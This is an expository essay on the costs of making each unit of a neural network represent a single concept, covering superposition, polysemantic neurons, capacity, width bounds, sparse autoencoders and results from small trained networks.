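# What it costs to make each unit of a neural network stand for one concept

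## What it means to give each concept its own unit

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list on. Each number belongs to one unit, also called a neuron. A trained network would be much easier to understand if each unit stood for one thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine an image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Some real neurons come close to that, but many do not. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* mentions a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responds to the faces of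 cats and the fronts of cars.

Researchers can train a network to come closer to having one unit per concept, or translate its activations into such a form after training. Either approach may reduce accuracy, increase size, or represent the network less faithfully. Estimates of these effects depend heavily on what "one unit, one concept" means, and researchers use the phrase in several senses.

### Layers, units and features

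Take a layer with three units. For a given input its activations form a vector h = (h₁, h₂, h₃), a point in three-dimensional space, and each unit is one axis of that space. Most work on the subject assumes that a network represents a property of the input as a direction in the space, which may or may not lie along an axis. Such a property is a feature. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present with strength fᵢ, the layer holds the sum

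h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Suppose "French" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "poetry" the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). A French poem, with both features at strength 1, gives h = (1, 0.6, 0.8). A later layer can compute the strength of the poetry feature by multiplying h by the poetry direction entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 0 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The French part contributes nothing because the two directions are at right angles.

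A feature is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it would include a blend of cat and car. The second, "any property that people understand", would exclude a chemical structure that nobody has yet noticed, though a network that predicts how proteins fold may pick it up. They mostly used the third, which they admit is slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. That definition is awkward here because it assumes that every feature would get its own unit in a wide enough network. It is safer to define a feature more loosely, as any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept is then a property that people can name and recognise.

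In some parts of a neural network, there is no reason for features to line up with the axes. For example, one can rotate all the word vectors at the entrance of a language model, undo the rotation in the weights applied to them, and get exactly the same behaviour with completely different axes. This freedom disappears where the architecture applies a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The layer then has a privileged basis, meaning that its axes are special. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis, since asking what a single axis means only makes sense there. A privileged basis encourages features to align with units but does not guarantee that they will.

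### Local, sparse and dense codes

Neuroscientists have older terms for the same choice. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) sorts codes by their activity ratio, the fraction of units active at any one time. In a local code, a single active unit represents each item, as each key on a computer keyboard represents one character. In a dense distributed code, about half of the units are active for a typical item, and identifying the item requires looking at all the units, as with the binary ASCII codes for the same characters. Sparse distributed codes lie in between, with a small subset of units active for each item.

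Olah (2023) compares such codes in *Distributed Representations* using coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four shapes in four colours give sixteen possible objects, which the codes represent as follows.

| Code | Units needed | Active for one object | What one unit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | one coloured shape, e.g. "red circle" |
| Compositional (sparse) | 8 | 2 | one colour or one shape |
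| Dense | 4 | 2 on average | nothing nameable |

Both the local and the compositional code give each concept its own unit. They disagree about what the concepts are, and one needs twice as many units as the other. The extra units buy something. From the local code, a later unit can use a simple weighted sum to fire for black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles; no weighted sum of separate colour and shape units can do that. So the number of units that a "one concept each" rule demands depends on the list of concepts before it depends on anything about the network. (How many items each kind of code can hold in principle is a matter of counting, and the gap between local and dense codes grows very fast with the number of units.)

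Sparse activations do not make a unit meaningful. Földiák points out that one could assign each item a few random units from a large pool. The resulting code would be just as sparse as one whose units stand for real properties, but none of its units would mean anything by itself. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, also distinguish sparseness, where few units are active for each input, from selectivity, where each unit is active for few inputs. They note that selectivity does not guarantee sparseness, because if all units in a layer rise and fall together, each can be highly selective while the layer as a whole is either silent or fully active.

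### Polysemantic units and superposition

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, define a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron as one that activates for several unrelated features. They add that whether a neuron is monosemantic can be subtle, because it depends on what counts as one feature. Researchers can measure monosemanticity when they have built the features themselves. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) switches on one feature at a time and divides a neuron's strongest response by the sum of its positive responses to all features. A neuron that responds with 1 to one feature, 0.25 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.8. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, a threshold it describes as arbitrary.

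The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Three dimensions hold at most three directions at right angles to one another, so with a fourth feature at least one pair must overlap. If "cookery" in the three-unit layer above has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), an English recipe produces a reading of 0.6 for French even though it contains no French, an error called interference. If features are rarely active together, a network can often tolerate the interference or filter it out.

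Gurnee and colleagues describe polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition, and often it may be. The inference does not run backwards, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show why with an example small enough to check by hand. Put two features in two units, French text along (1, 0) and computer code along (0, 1). Each unit is monosemantic. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, so that French lies along (0.71, 0.71) and code along (−0.71, 0.71). The activations become

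h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both units now respond to both features, and unit 2 responds to them identically. Yet the directions are still at right angles. Multiplying h with the French direction gives (f₁ − f₂)/2 + (f₁ + f₂)/2 = f₁, the exact strength of the French feature, however much code is present. There are two features in two dimensions, no interference and no lost information. The units are polysemantic only because the axes point the wrong way. (Incidentally, unit 1 would get a perfect score on the numerical measure above, which ignores negative responses.)

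The example requires activations that can both rise and fall. If features can only push activations up from zero, no feature's direction has a negative entry, so two directions are at right angles only when no unit takes part in both. In a layer with ReLU units, the rotation works only around a positive resting level. Harmless rotation is therefore a less likely explanation in some layers than in others, but researchers still have to rule it out case by case.

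Before widening a layer, it is worth checking whether its features are only rotated relative to its units, because rotating the axes back would then give every feature its own unit without adding any. Under superposition, the layer represents more features than it has units, so no rotation can separate them all, and one must either widen the layer or leave some features out.

A unit can also look polysemantic because the observer has drawn up the wrong list of concepts. Suppose a neuron fires in contexts that mean "lender" and in contexts that mean "riverside". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that it may be tracking the word "bank" rather than combining two unrelated concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, go further and treat a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs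 that activate a neuron then always form some concept, and the neuron is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. This is true by definition, but a set such as "tigers and cars" does not help people read a network, and that was the reason for wanting single-concept units.

### When a unit counts as monosemantic

Nobody has a full list of a network's features except in small artificial examples, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five criteria in use: the inputs that activate the unit are coherent, the unit reliably detects some concept, a short description covers its behaviour, it has a single causal role in the computation, and nobody can break it down into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Several of the known cases involve the units of sparse autoencoders, which are called latents. A sparse autoencoder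 is a wide, sparsely active layer that researchers train to reconstruct the activations of another layer.

The easiest way to test whether a unit stands for one concept is to check whether the inputs that activate it have something in common, but this test is also the most likely to mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most strongly activated one coordinate of the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia reported dated events, and those from novels described people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and misidentified what the coordinate represents.

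Precision and recall measure how reliably a unit detects a concept. Precision is the share of the unit's activations in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit activates. High recall with low precision suggests that the unit is polysemantic or stands for something broader than the concept being tested. If precision is high but recall is low, this suggests that the unit stands for something narrower, such as French nouns when the researcher was looking for French.

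*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that meets the test of coherence but fails on recall. It activates on words that start with S, and a person browsing its activations would readily label it that way, but it doesn't activate on "short". Another latent, which responds specifically to "short", activates instead and also carries the information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by switching latents off and measuring the model's ability to name the letter. The "short" latent therefore has a problem with causal role, because it cleanly detects one word but represents both the word and its first letter.

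A short description of a neuron may be unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week". The neuron activates on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". They also distinguish between a concept that a neuron encodes and one that the network uses. To test for use, they give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with the value it takes for a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match. A neuron can track years perfectly and still fail this test if later layers get information about the year from elsewhere.

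Indivisibility may be the most troublesome of the five tests. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found a latent for "Einstein" and decomposed its direction into parts that stand for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The latent counts as monosemantic if a short description is enough, but not if its concept must be indivisible, because it is a compound like the "red circle" unit of the local code.

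*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two conditions make a unit monosemantic. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The paper treats other criteria as evidence of monosemanticity or as properties that make a unit convenient for people to work with. The second condition is sensible for a concept like Einstein, because whether it counts as one concept can depend on the purpose of the explanation. The first is demanding, because testing for a causal variable requires interventions on the network, and many studies examine only activations. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, requires that a unit's activation reliably correspond to one semantic pattern, which is a standard for what the unit detects.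 Two studies may therefore disagree about the trade-offs of monosemantic units simply because they define "monosemantic" differently.

### Ways to impose it, and what it can cost

Researchers have four main ways of getting single-concept units. They can add a penalty to the training loss, so that the network minimises its usual error plus a weighted term that grows when units respond to mixed inputs. They can change the architecture, for example with an activation rule that keeps only the few largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They can train each unit of a layer to match a concept label, which fixes the units' meanings in advance but limits them to concepts that someone has annotated. Or they can leave the network as it is and fit a separate dictionary to its activations afterwards, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used one to decompose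 a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. These methods can be combined. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes adding a penalty of the first kind to the training of sparse autoencoders.

The most direct way to measure the effect of the constraint is the extra loss at a fixed width. Let L(m) be the loss of an ordinary network whose layer has m units, and L₁(m) the loss of a network of the same width in which each unit must stand for one concept. The extra loss is L₁(m) − L(m). We can also fix the loss and count the units the constrained network needs to match the ordinary one. Both measures come from the same two curves, but they can give very different impressions of the effect. Where the curves are nearly flat, the constrained network may need an enormous number of extra units to close a tiny difference in loss.

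A wider layer needs more parameters and computation. A fully connected layer with four times as many units has about four times as many incoming and outgoing weights. Computation can grow more slowly if most units are zero on any given input and the hardware can skip them. A dictionary also adds weights, about 4.2 million for one with 4,096 latents fitted to a layer of 512 neurons.

Distortion is harder to quantify. The single-concept version of a network may drop features that the original represents. It may also split a feature, as when one latent responds to words with a capital L and another to words with a small l, which Chanin and colleagues regard as harmless for many purposes. Or it may hide one feature in another's latent, as when the latent for "short" also encodes that the word starts with S. They call this absorption. It may not increase the loss, because the latents for "short"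 and for words starting with S can still reconstruct the activations perfectly together.

Some of these problems would remain even under the best possible training, while others come from a particular method. Four features in three dimensions must overlap, for example, but Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity penalty, which is lower when a sparse autoencoder uses one latent where two would represent the input more accurately.

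## How many concepts fit in a layer with and without shared units

A layer that gives each feature its own unit holds as many features as it has units, so a million features need a million units. If features share units, far fewer units may be enough. The number needed depends mainly on how many features are active at once and on how later layers read them.

To compare the two arrangements, write the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, with one row for each of the m units and one column for each of the d features. The sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … then becomes

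h = Wf,

where f lists the strengths of all d features. If each feature has its own unit, every column of W has one nonzero entry and no two columns use the same row.

### Interference

A later layer reads feature i by multiplying h with a readout direction v. The result is

v·h = (v·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (v·wⱼ)fⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal, and a good readout makes v·wᵢ equal to 1. The sum is the interference.

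A feature can often be read more accurately along a direction other than its own. In the three-unit layer of the previous section, French had the direction (1, 0, 0), poetry (0, 0.6, 0.8) and cookery (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an English recipe produced a false reading of 0.6 for French. Reading French along (1, −0.75, 0.5625) instead removes this error, because it gives 1 for French, 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for cookery and −0.45 + 0.45 = 0 for poetry. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make the general point in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a feature's readout direction has to avoid the directions of the other features, but the features' own directions may overlap one another a great deal. The new readout vector is about 1.4 times as long as the old one, so it amplifies random noise by the same factor. Apart from this added noise, three features in three dimensions can overlap without causing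 false readings, as long as none of their directions is a combination of the other two.

Adding a fourth feature makes some interference unavoidable. For d features represented by directions of length 1 in a layer of m units, Shi and colleagues give a minimum of d(d − m)/m for the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct features. The minimum per feature is (d − m)/m, which equals 1 when there are twice as many features as units. At this minimum, the interference is on average as strong as the signal if later layers read each feature along its own direction and all features vary equally and independently. Making the features rarer does not change this ratio, because signal and interference become rarer together, but it does change how well a nonlinear readout can reduce the interference.

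In some cases, no readout can tell two combinations of features apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It places red, green and blue in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, and describes every colour as a sum of the three. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). But if at most two of the three colours are ever present, each point corresponds to only one combination. Sharing units therefore depends on most combinations of features never occurring, or at least being rare.

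### Two features in one unit

The smallest case has two features and one unit. Elhage and colleagues compared the options for this case, and the calculations are short enough to do by hand.

Suppose the features are equally important. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and when active it has a strength anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The unit can store the difference

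h = f₁ − f₂,

and the next layer can read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is active, with strength 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the readings are 0.8 and 0, both correct. The ReLU has erased the interference because it was negative. If the second is also active, with strength 0.3, then h = 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0. Both are too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller of two such random strengths averages 1/6, there are two errors, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected squared error is p²/3.

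The alternative is to give the unit to one feature and always guess the mean of the other, p/2. The first feature then has no error, and the error on the second is its variance, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing has the smaller error when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7.

Sharing gives a lower error at least when each feature is active less than 4/7 of the time, and a better readout of the shared unit might raise this threshold. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the error is 0.00083 with sharing and 0.0160 with a dedicated unit, about 19 times as large.

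All of this reduction in error comes from the ReLU. The best linear readout of h, with a constant added, accounts for half the variance of each feature. Its total error is therefore p/3 − p²/4, the same as the dedicated unit's error.

The saving also depends on the values the features take and how often they occur together. Shi and colleagues work through features that are either fully on or fully off, which cancel when they appear together and leave h = 0. At p = 0.05 the dedicated unit then has only about ten times the error of the shared one. Whether the features are independent matters even more. If they are active together with probability q, the shared unit's error is q/3. Two features can therefore share a unit without loss if they never occur together, but should not share one in this way if they always do.

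Whether to share a unit also depends on how much errors on each feature matter. At p = 0.05, a shared unit is better than a dedicated one until errors on the more important feature count about 37 times as much as errors on the other. Above that ratio, it is better to dedicate the unit to the more important feature and leave the other unrepresented.

### Dividing up the dimensions

In a larger layer each feature may overlap with many others to different degrees. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each one gets. They define the capacity of feature i as

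Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum now includes feature i itself. A direction at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and overlaps reduce it. In the two-feature example the directions are 1 and −1, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The three colours in the plane get 2/3 each.

The capacities can add up to less than the number of dimensions, but never more. French, poetry and cookery have capacities of about 0.74, 0.81 and 0.63, a total of 2.18 in a three-dimensional layer, because their directions overlap even though they don't need to. Capacity also doesn't depend on where the axes are. A feature with capacity 1 has a dimension to itself, but that dimension may run diagonally across several units, as in the rotated example of the previous section.

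The best division of capacity follows from a standard argument in economics. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss falls when the feature receives a little more capacity. If two features each have a fraction of a dimension and one has a higher marginal benefit, moving capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. At the optimum, all features with a fraction of a dimension must therefore have the same marginal benefit. A feature whose marginal benefit is above this level even when it has a whole dimension keeps the whole dimension, and one whose marginal benefit is below this level even when it has no capacity gets none.

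Whether a network represents any features only partially depends on the returns from giving a feature more capacity. If those returns diminish, spreading capacity across features works best. If they increase, partial representation wastes capacity, so the best network represents some features fully and drops the rest.

To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solved a small model exactly. Its target is a weighted sum of squared features, each weight vᵢ being that feature's importance, and the network has fewer units than there are features. The answer depends on kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Sharing can be optimal only if the kurtosis κ is above 3, in which case a feature receives a fraction of a dimension when

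2λ/(κ − 1) < vᵢ < λ.

Here λ is the marginal value of capacity, which depends on the number of features and the number of dimensions. Rare features have high kurtosis. For a feature that is uniform between −a and a with probability p and zero otherwise, the kurtosis is 1.8/p. Sharing can help only when this exceeds 3, so p must be below 0.6.

With six such features in three dimensions, each active 5% of the time, κ is 36. If all six are equally important, each gets half a dimension, and by the model's loss formula the error is about a ninth of what it would be if three features had whole dimensions and three had none. If the importance of one feature then varies, it gets a whole dimension when it is at least 2.3 times as important as each of the others, none when it is below about 9% of their importance, and part of one in between. At κ = 3 there is no middle range, and the feature goes from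 no dimension to a whole one as soon as it becomes more important than the others.

Giving each feature its own dimension therefore doesn't hurt performance when features are active often, or when a few matter much more than the rest, because the best network would do this anyway. The exact thresholds are specific to this model, but the marginal argument requires only that more capacity never hurts and that every division of capacity within the limits is achievable. Small trained networks show the same three outcomes, with different boundaries between them.

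How features share units also affects how readable the units are. If features share in pairs, some choice of axes makes each unit respond to only two features. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, however, all the features that share units overlap in one large block, and every unit in the block responds to many of them whatever axes are chosen.

### How wide the layer has to be

Suppose that at most k of the d features are active on any input, with strengths between −1 and 1. How many units does the layer need for all d readings to be accurate?

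The overlap between random directions gives a rough estimate of how many dimensions, m, a layer needs. Two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√m, with either sign. When k features are active, their contributions to the reading of some other feature partly cancel, and the sum is typically about √(k/m). To keep that sum below a fixed tolerance, m must grow in proportion to k. For an unlucky set of k features, however, all the overlaps may have the same sign and add up to about k/√m, so m must grow in proportion to k². The full answer also includes logarithms because all d readings have to be right at once.

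The table gives the resulting scaling for a million features, a hundred of which are active. All constants are dropped, and the k² row also omits logarithms, so every row except the first shows only a rate of growth and can't be used as a design for a layer.

| How later layers read the features | Width grows as | For d = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature has its own unit | d | 1,000,000 |
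| One linear readout, accurate for every combination | k² | 10,000 |
| One linear readout, accurate for a given combination with high probability | k log d | 1,400 |
| Sparse optimisation, exact for every combination | k log(d/k) | 920 |

Garg and colleagues proved the second row, up to logarithmic factors. A layer of the stated width is enough because it has room for directions that overlap by less than ε/k, where ε is the permitted error, so k overlaps add up to less than ε. If the layer is much narrower, then for any choice of directions, some readout direction must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k features. At least half of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates k of the same-signed features produces an error above ε.

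Adding a bias and a ReLU after the readout does not improve the scaling. The ReLU was decisive in the two-feature example, but there a wrong answer was acceptable when both features were active, as long as it was rare. Garg and colleagues require the right answer for every allowed combination.

The dropped constants matter a lot at this size. Garg and colleagues' proof uses random directions. With its explicit constants, a hundred active features and a tolerance of 1/2 require about 2.2 million units, more than one per feature. (A tolerance of 1/2 is just enough to tell a fully active feature from an absent one.) Ten active features require about 22,000 units by the same formula. More regular arrangements need fewer units. For directions that all overlap by the same smallest possible amount, Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculated exactly how many on/off features can be active before a ReLU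 readout fails to identify them. The limit is roughly half the square root of the width, so a hundred active features require just under 40,000 units. Such arrangements exist only for certain combinations of d and m, so even this figure is only a guide.

Fewer units are needed if occasional failures are acceptable. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws the directions at random. With a million features, a hundred of them active, and no other noise, about 15,300 units are enough to give a 99% probability that every reading is within 1/2 of its true value. This figure includes the constants and is about 65 times smaller than the million units needed to give each feature its own. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same contrast for ReLU readouts, where a layer of width m can handle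 on the order of m/log d active features if they are random, but only about √m in the worst case.

For trained networks, the high-probability figure is probably the better guide, since training rewards accuracy on typical inputs. But real features do not occur at random. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which occur together so often that pointing them in similar directions helps the network read both. The same overlap interferes when someone writes about Christmas in July. A network can thus have low average loss and still make errors on unusual combinations that dedicated units would avoid.

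The last row of the table comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It doesn't require each feature to have a fixed readout direction. Given h, the decoder finds the list of feature strengths z that satisfies Wz = h and has the smallest sum of absolute values. For suitable matrices W, including random ones, this recovers any k active features exactly. Because the decoder works on all the features together, it can account for interference that would cause errors in a fixed readout.

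But one layer of a network cannot run such a search. Vompa points out that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can run iterative algorithms of this kind over several layers, so in principle a model could store features more densely than any linear readout could recover. This doesn't show that trained models do so. If they do, they save width but need extra computation every time they use the features.

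### Precision and readout weights

How many features a layer can hold depends on both the number of units and how precisely each unit stores its value. With unlimited precision, a single unit could hold any number of features, for example by interleaving their decimal digits. Shi and colleagues point out that if each unit has a finite number of distinguishable values, the layer can distinguish at most as many inputs as it has combinations of values.

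In the running example, specifying which hundred of the million features are active takes about 1,470 bits. If each unit stores 8 bits, any scheme needs at least 184 units, even before it records how strongly each feature is active. The 920 units in the compressed-sensing row are therefore not far above the minimum. A million on/off units could store a million bits, so they use almost none of their capacity.

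The spare room makes a dedicated layer more tolerant of noise, which only has to stay smaller than the difference between an active and an inactive unit. In a shared layer, noise and interference together have to stay within the margin for error. Vompa treats them as independent, so their variances add, and a layer with strong interference can tolerate very little noise before its readings fail. A network that runs at low numerical precision therefore needs a wider shared layer than these noise-free widths suggest.

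Reading features out of shared units also takes weights. Each of the d features has a readout direction with m entries, so reading them all takes md weights. At a width of 10,000, reading out a million features takes ten billion weights, while a dedicated layer needs none because its units are already the readings. These extra weights are mainly for people who want to see every feature, since the network itself may never need the full list. A next layer with n units reads n combinations of features, which takes mn weights if the features share units, or dn if they do not and the layer is fully connected, so by this count sharing makes the network smaller.

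### Storing features and computing them

Everything so far concerns existing features that only have to remain recoverable when compressed into fewer dimensions. A network also has to compute new features. For example, it may have to combine "French" and "poem" into "French poem", which is active only when both are. A dedicated unit can do this easily by computing ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one unit per combination, a million combinations take a million units.

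Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how far sharing can reduce that number. Their lower bound rests on counting. Take a list of d′ pairs of input features and ask a network to report, in a specified order, which pairs are fully active. The architecture is fixed, but setting its parameters differently must be enough to obtain any other order. There are d′! possible orders, so the parameters need at least that many different settings, which takes log₂(d′!) bits. For a million outputs this is about 18.5 million bits, and in general it grows as d′ log d′. If the network consists of a constant number of layers with m × m weights, and each weight has a constant number of bits, then m² must grow at least that fast, and the width at least as fast as

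√(d′ log d′).

Storing the same d′ outputs takes a width that grows only as log d′, as long as few of them are active together. With constants dropped and logarithms in base 2, a layer needs about 20 units to store a million outputs and about 4,500 to compute them, both far fewer than one unit per output. The number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its width m, while the number it can compute grows no faster than m²/log m.

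The bound holds for any activation function, even if only two inputs are active at a time. It has the same order if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of the relevant inputs. Its main weakness is that it applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any task in a family, and almost all the bits specify which task. The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs does not matter.

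For a single fixed task it may not apply at all. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that makes the AND of every possible pair of inputs readable from one layer. Its width grows more slowly than Adler and Shavit's bound, because a network that computes every pair needs no instructions about which pairs to compute. (The version for inputs with their own units has a width of order log⁸ d. That sounds tiny, but for a million inputs it is about 25 billion, so the saving exists only at sizes nobody will build.)

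Adler and Shavit also showed how to come close to their bound. In the simplest version of their network, each output gets a random set of units, and both of its inputs send a signal of 1 to every unit in the set. A bias of −1 and a ReLU keep those units at zero unless both inputs are active. Because the sets overlap, some units activate when they should not. The network then averages over each output's set to reduce these errors and applies thresholds to remove the rest. Inputs used by many outputs need other constructions. The complete network gives exact answers with a width of order √d′ log d′, or about 20,000 for a million outputs, ignoring constant factors.

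That construction assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order v2ᵛ log d. With a hundred active features, as in the running example, the factor has more than thirty digits, which cancels the reduction in width from sharing units. A better construction might need less width, and trained networks may manage with approximate answers. But the small widths in the earlier table don't show that a network that narrow could compute with a million features.

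The counting argument applies whether or not features share units. Suppose a network must compute any chosen million pairs from a million inputs. Specifying the pairs takes at least 39 million bits in any network. A network with a dedicated unit for each pair needs to record only the two inputs to each unit, at about 20 bits per input, or 40 million bits in total. It has far more units than the shared network, but its wiring can be described in close to the minimum number of bits. The large storage requirement comes from recording that wiring as a full matrix, which for a million inputs and a million outputs has a trillion entries, nearly all of them zero.

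## Small networks whose true features are known

The calculations so far describe the best possible network, but training may produce a worse one. To find out what training does, researchers train small networks on artificial data. They choose the features, how often each is active, and how much each matters, so they can check every unit against a complete list of the features.

### When units begin to share

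Elhage and colleagues generated features that were active at random, as in the two-feature example of the previous section. The network had to compress them into a narrow layer and reconstruct them at the output. In the first experiments only the output had a ReLU, so the narrow layer had no privileged basis. They then added a ReLU to the narrow layer as well. In the smallest of these networks, five units had to represent ten features, each 25% less important than the one before.

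| Probability that a feature is active | What the five units do |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Each stands for one feature, and five features are missing |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Three stand for one feature each, two share three features |
| 0.15 | Two stand for one feature each, three share five features |
| 0.12 | One stands for one feature, four share six features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | All five share eight features |
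| 0.04 or less | Each feature has its own pair of units |

They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss, though typical networks often looked similar to it. Five units form exactly ten pairs, so the last row has a pair for every feature.

The earlier calculations suggest that limiting each unit to one feature does not increase the loss here if features are active at least half the time. If features are rare, a network with this limit must drop five features. Those five carry 19% of the total importance, so the network's loss would be 19% of the loss of a network that guessed the average for every feature. Adding five units would bring the loss to zero.

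The hidden ReLU doesn't help with this task, and the networks learned to bypass it where possible. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which requires a nonlinearity. Computing the absolute value of one feature takes two dedicated units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features, 40 units and each feature 20% less important than the one before, all units were monosemantic when features were active 30% of the time. At 10%, a few units responded to more than one feature, and at 0.1% every unit responded to many. Between 10% and 0.1%, the units for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while many others had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several minor ones. Such a unit would look monosemantic to anyone who examined only its strongest activations.

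Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with n units and superposition performs about as well as a monosemantic one with kn units. They do not estimate k, but it has an upper limit in their small networks. Two hundred dedicated units compute all 100 absolute values exactly, so k is at most 5 for their 40-unit network, and it is at most 2 for the ten-feature network. But a monosemantic network with only 40 units could compute the 20 most important absolute values and drop the other 80, which together carry 1.2% of the importance. Giving each unit one concept can therefore require up to five times the width, or add a loss of about 1% at the same width, although that 1% may still be many times the loss of the network with superposition. Both numbers depend on how quickly importance falls from one feature to the next. Elhage and colleagues chose that curve for their data and leave open how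 to estimate it for real networks.

*Toy Models of Superposition* removes superposition from its toy networks by adding an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the hidden layer's absolute activations. The penalty makes the network drop features below a certain importance, and the loss rises. Part of the rise may come from the penalty itself rather than from having fewer features, because the penalty also favours smaller activations for the features that remain. The paper predicts that removing superposition from language models would greatly reduce their performance, because many of their features are extremely rare, such as those for people with only a modest public presence. It also predicts less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each input, because computation limits a network more than the number of units does.

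### More single-feature units at the same loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that a network can have units that each stand for one concept without performing worse, if training starts from different initial parameters. Their data has 512 features, each active one time in 64, so about eight are active at once. A fixed random matrix compresses them into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover all 512 from those. The features therefore already overlap in the input, and the experiment tests how training divides the task of separating them among the hidden units.

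Networks with 1,024 hidden units reached the same loss when trained at different learning rates, but their units represented the features very differently. At low rates, many units responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each, five had two, and the remaining four had units that fell just short of the threshold for monosemanticity.

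The monosemantic units had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias makes sense for a unit that reads one feature from a compressed input, because small readings are probably interference from other features. In one trained network, a typical monosemantic unit stayed at zero until its feature reached a strength of about 0.4. When Jermyn and colleagues made the features four times rarer, interference became less common and the threshold fell to about 0.3. A second unit for the same feature lets the network respond differently to medium and strong readings.

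This suggested starting all biases near −1, where no unit activates on any input and training has no gradient to follow. A small weight decay on the biases then moves them slowly towards zero until the first units start to respond. The decay stops halfway through training, and from then on the network minimises only its ordinary loss. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. They also matched the best networks trained with an L1 penalty on both loss and monosemanticity. Too strong a penalty raised the loss, and too weak a penalty left more units polysemantic. When a network has spare units, then, at least some of the increase in loss under an L1 penalty comes from the penalty itself rather than from monosemanticity.

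The results differ when units are scarce. Jermyn and colleagues compared networks of the same width with and without the negative start. From 16 to 128 units the losses were indistinguishable, which is surprising because sharing units between features ought to be most useful in the smallest networks. With 256, 384 and 512 units the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and above 512, where there are more units than features, they did better.

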